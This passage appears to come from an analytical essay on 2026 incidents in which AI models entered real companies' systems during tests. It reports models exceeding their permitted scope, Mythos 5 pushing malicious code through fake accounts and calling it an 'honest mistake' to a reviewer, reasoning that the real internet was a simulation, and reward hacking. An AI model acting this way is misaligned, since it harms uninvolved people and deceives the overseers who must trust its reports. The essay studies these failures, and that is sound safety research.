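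The explanations are compatible. A strong tendency to finish the task could have led a model to believe whatever let it continue, and the false instruction made that belief easier to defend. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find one, as one would expect if several causes acted together.

### Bad instructions and an open connection

A reader of the transcripts can establish most of the facts about the set-up. They contain the full instructions, and the replies from outside systems show that the connection was open. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, but the open connection doesn't explain why the models were willing to attack what they found.

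Replaying a run with changes can show how much difference better instructions would have made. The researchers replayed Mythos 5's run from points close to its harmful actions and added a reminder to interact only with systems named in the task. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a model continues a course of action mainly because it is already following it.

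When revised instructions let the internal research model end a broken exercise without penalty, it did so in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Both results suggest that careful test design would have prevented a lot of harm. But a model that stops following a clear limit after three turns is also flawed.

A separate incident helps isolate the effect of the false statement. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran tests in which it deliberately gave models internet access. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond what it was permitted to do in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to the project of a developer uninvolved in the test and used fake accounts to press for its approval. When a reviewer objected, the model called the problem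 an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again.

So Mythos 5 could behave recklessly without being told that it had no internet access. The comparison isn't perfect, because AISI's tests had faults too. In some exercises, the instructions prohibited using the network that the intended solution required, and Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in 7 of 10 such runs. Mythos 5 also deceived the reviewer, so Anthropic's finding of no concealment in the four earlier incidents doesn't extend to this one.

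### Believing that the internet was fake

In its written reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 treated 72% of the outputs it received as part of a simulation and clearly identified only three, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. Anthropic then showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output by itself, and they judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. The model could therefore recognise the signs, but something about its situation during the run kept it from doing so.

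To test whether the models' beliefs affected their actions, the researchers edited the transcripts at points where each model was about to attack or, for the internal model, had originally stopped. They measured continued attacks slightly differently for each model, so the figures can be compared only within a model, not between models.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Continued |
|---|---|---|
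| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that it was real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A direct ban from the operator | 0% |
| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| Internal research model | Its reasoning begins by stating that the target is real | 0% |

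Opus 4.7 comes closest to having made a mistake in the sense used earlier, where a system does not know that it is causing harm. It already knew the company was real, so more proof of that made no difference. But it thought it had permission, and it mostly stopped when the transcript showed that it didn't. The mistake was still careless. Opus 4.7 said it was authorised in 75% of its answers, but it always conceded that its actions were not permitted when the researchers asked who had authorised it and whether the authorisation covered a real company's systems.

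Mythos 5 is harder to classify. When signs of reality were added, the share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it attacked just as often. An innocent false belief can't easily explain that. An explicit statement that the target was real did stop it from following its original plan, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Mythos 5 may have held back only when it was certain of doing real harm, which is roughly what people mean by recklessness. Or it may have taken such a blunt statement as a hint about what the testers wanted.

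The model's answers to questions were inconsistent. Soon after committing to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of answers, but this fell almost to zero later in the run. It also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that the answer was a private note its operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. An investigator who asked only once could have concluded either that the model recognised the possible harm or that it did not.

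Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's internal activations into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called its surroundings simulated, the tool produced descriptions of a real environment. This might mean that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but the tool can invent things, and Anthropic considers the evidence weak. Anthropic had earlier reported in the model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks, that internal evidence showed Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive. That finding makes innocent confusion less likely in general, but it comes from other tests and can't establish what the model knew during this one.

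These results are hard to classify as either misalignment or a mistake. Mythos 5's pursuit of the task may have biased it towards the false conclusion that the internet was fake, because that conclusion allowed it to continue.

Only the training record can show where such a belief came from. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying, correctly each time, that it was in a simulation. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulated settings may tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. If the feedback in those settings was correct, this would be a robustness failure. However, many of the episodes came from flawed tasks with no available solution, so some of the feedback may also have been wrong. Testing the explanation properly would require retraining the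 model with fewer simulations or better tasks.

### Finishing the task at any cost

Mythos 5's transcript has almost 1,900 actions, most of them aimed at getting its software published. A reader can tell from the transcript that the model was extremely persistent, but not what its training had rewarded.

Altered tests can measure how far a model will go to finish a task. Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model thought its situation was fake in some way, and this time it was correct. The simulation therefore can't establish how these models would treat systems they believed were real. XenoSpectrum reports a similar disagreement about why the newer models did better in the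 AISI scenario. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised a test.

The training record contains the best evidence for this explanation. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. The second version's training omitted these tasks and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls omitting the tasks a mistake. Because the versions differed in both tasks and rewards, comparing them can't show which change mattered more.

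In a later, more informative experiment, Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's training, using a wider set of such tasks. It scored the models' biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1, and the model with the extra tasks 2.8. More of this training would quite likely have made Mythos 5's reasoning less biased. The experiment doesn't show whether it would have prevented the break-in, because it tested simulated scenarios rather than the incident itself.

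Even if the missing tasks were the cause, whether the incidents came from bad objectives or bad generalisation would depend on whether the choice of training tasks counts as part of the objective. The same was true of the coin agent's levels.

The rewards may also have been wrong more directly. Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in it. Anthropic infers from this decline that the rewards did not directly encourage the habit. That is reasonable, but occasional rewards could have kept the habit from disappearing, and the frequency of biased reasoning is weak evidence about recklessness.

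Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in their attempts to leave the test environment. It simulated an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that OpenAI's models broke into during a test in July. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did. But Mythos 5 was one of those eight, so the result doesn't directly support the idea that reward hacking caused Mythos 5's own incident.

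### Which comparison people had in mind

What explains the Mythos 5 incident depends on what we compare it with. If we compare it with the same exercise on an isolated network, the open connection made the difference. If we compare it with a replay in which the model is told plainly that the systems are real, the missing information made the difference. If we compare it with a version of Mythos 5 that had practised giving up on impossible tasks, the difference points to the training, although the evidence for this covers only biased reasoning in simulations.

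Most early commentators implicitly chose the isolated network as their comparison. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar drew the same lessons from Anthropic's disclosure as from OpenAI's, which he had called "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Simmons (2026) reported a similar view among security experts in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*. This is the useful comparison for people who have to secure a network, because they can close a connection but can't retrain Claude. The commentators were also working from the July account, in which Anthropic itself mainly emphasised the set-up.

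Other readers looked more closely at the models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* pointed out that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's incidents would have happened without prompting, and quoted a commentator who thought it unclear whether models were escaping on their own. Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* suggested that an agent can mistake ability for permission. That fits Opus 4.7 well, which assumed the real company was part of the exercise partly because it could reach it. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* noted that the September assessment contradicted Anthropic's July explanation.

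Models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during tests in 2026. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, groups Google's incident with those at OpenAI and Anthropic as cases of AI systems "capably pursuing goals their human supervisors would not approve of". This is a stronger claim than Anthropic's, that its models pursued only the exercise they had been given. The two readings differ partly in how they describe the same act, since breaking into a company can count as a goal or as an unacceptable means to an assigned one. Knowing that a model got into a company's systems isn't enough to choose between them for Meta or Google. That would require the kind of replays and training data that Anthropic used.

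METR published a proposal for independent investigations on 28 July, two days before Anthropic's first disclosure. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" drove a model's misbehaviour and how they arose from training and deployment. These are close to the motive and origin questions. Anthropic has since agreed to an investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. So it can ask the people who trained Mythos 5 what they knew when they left out the tasks that rewarded giving up.
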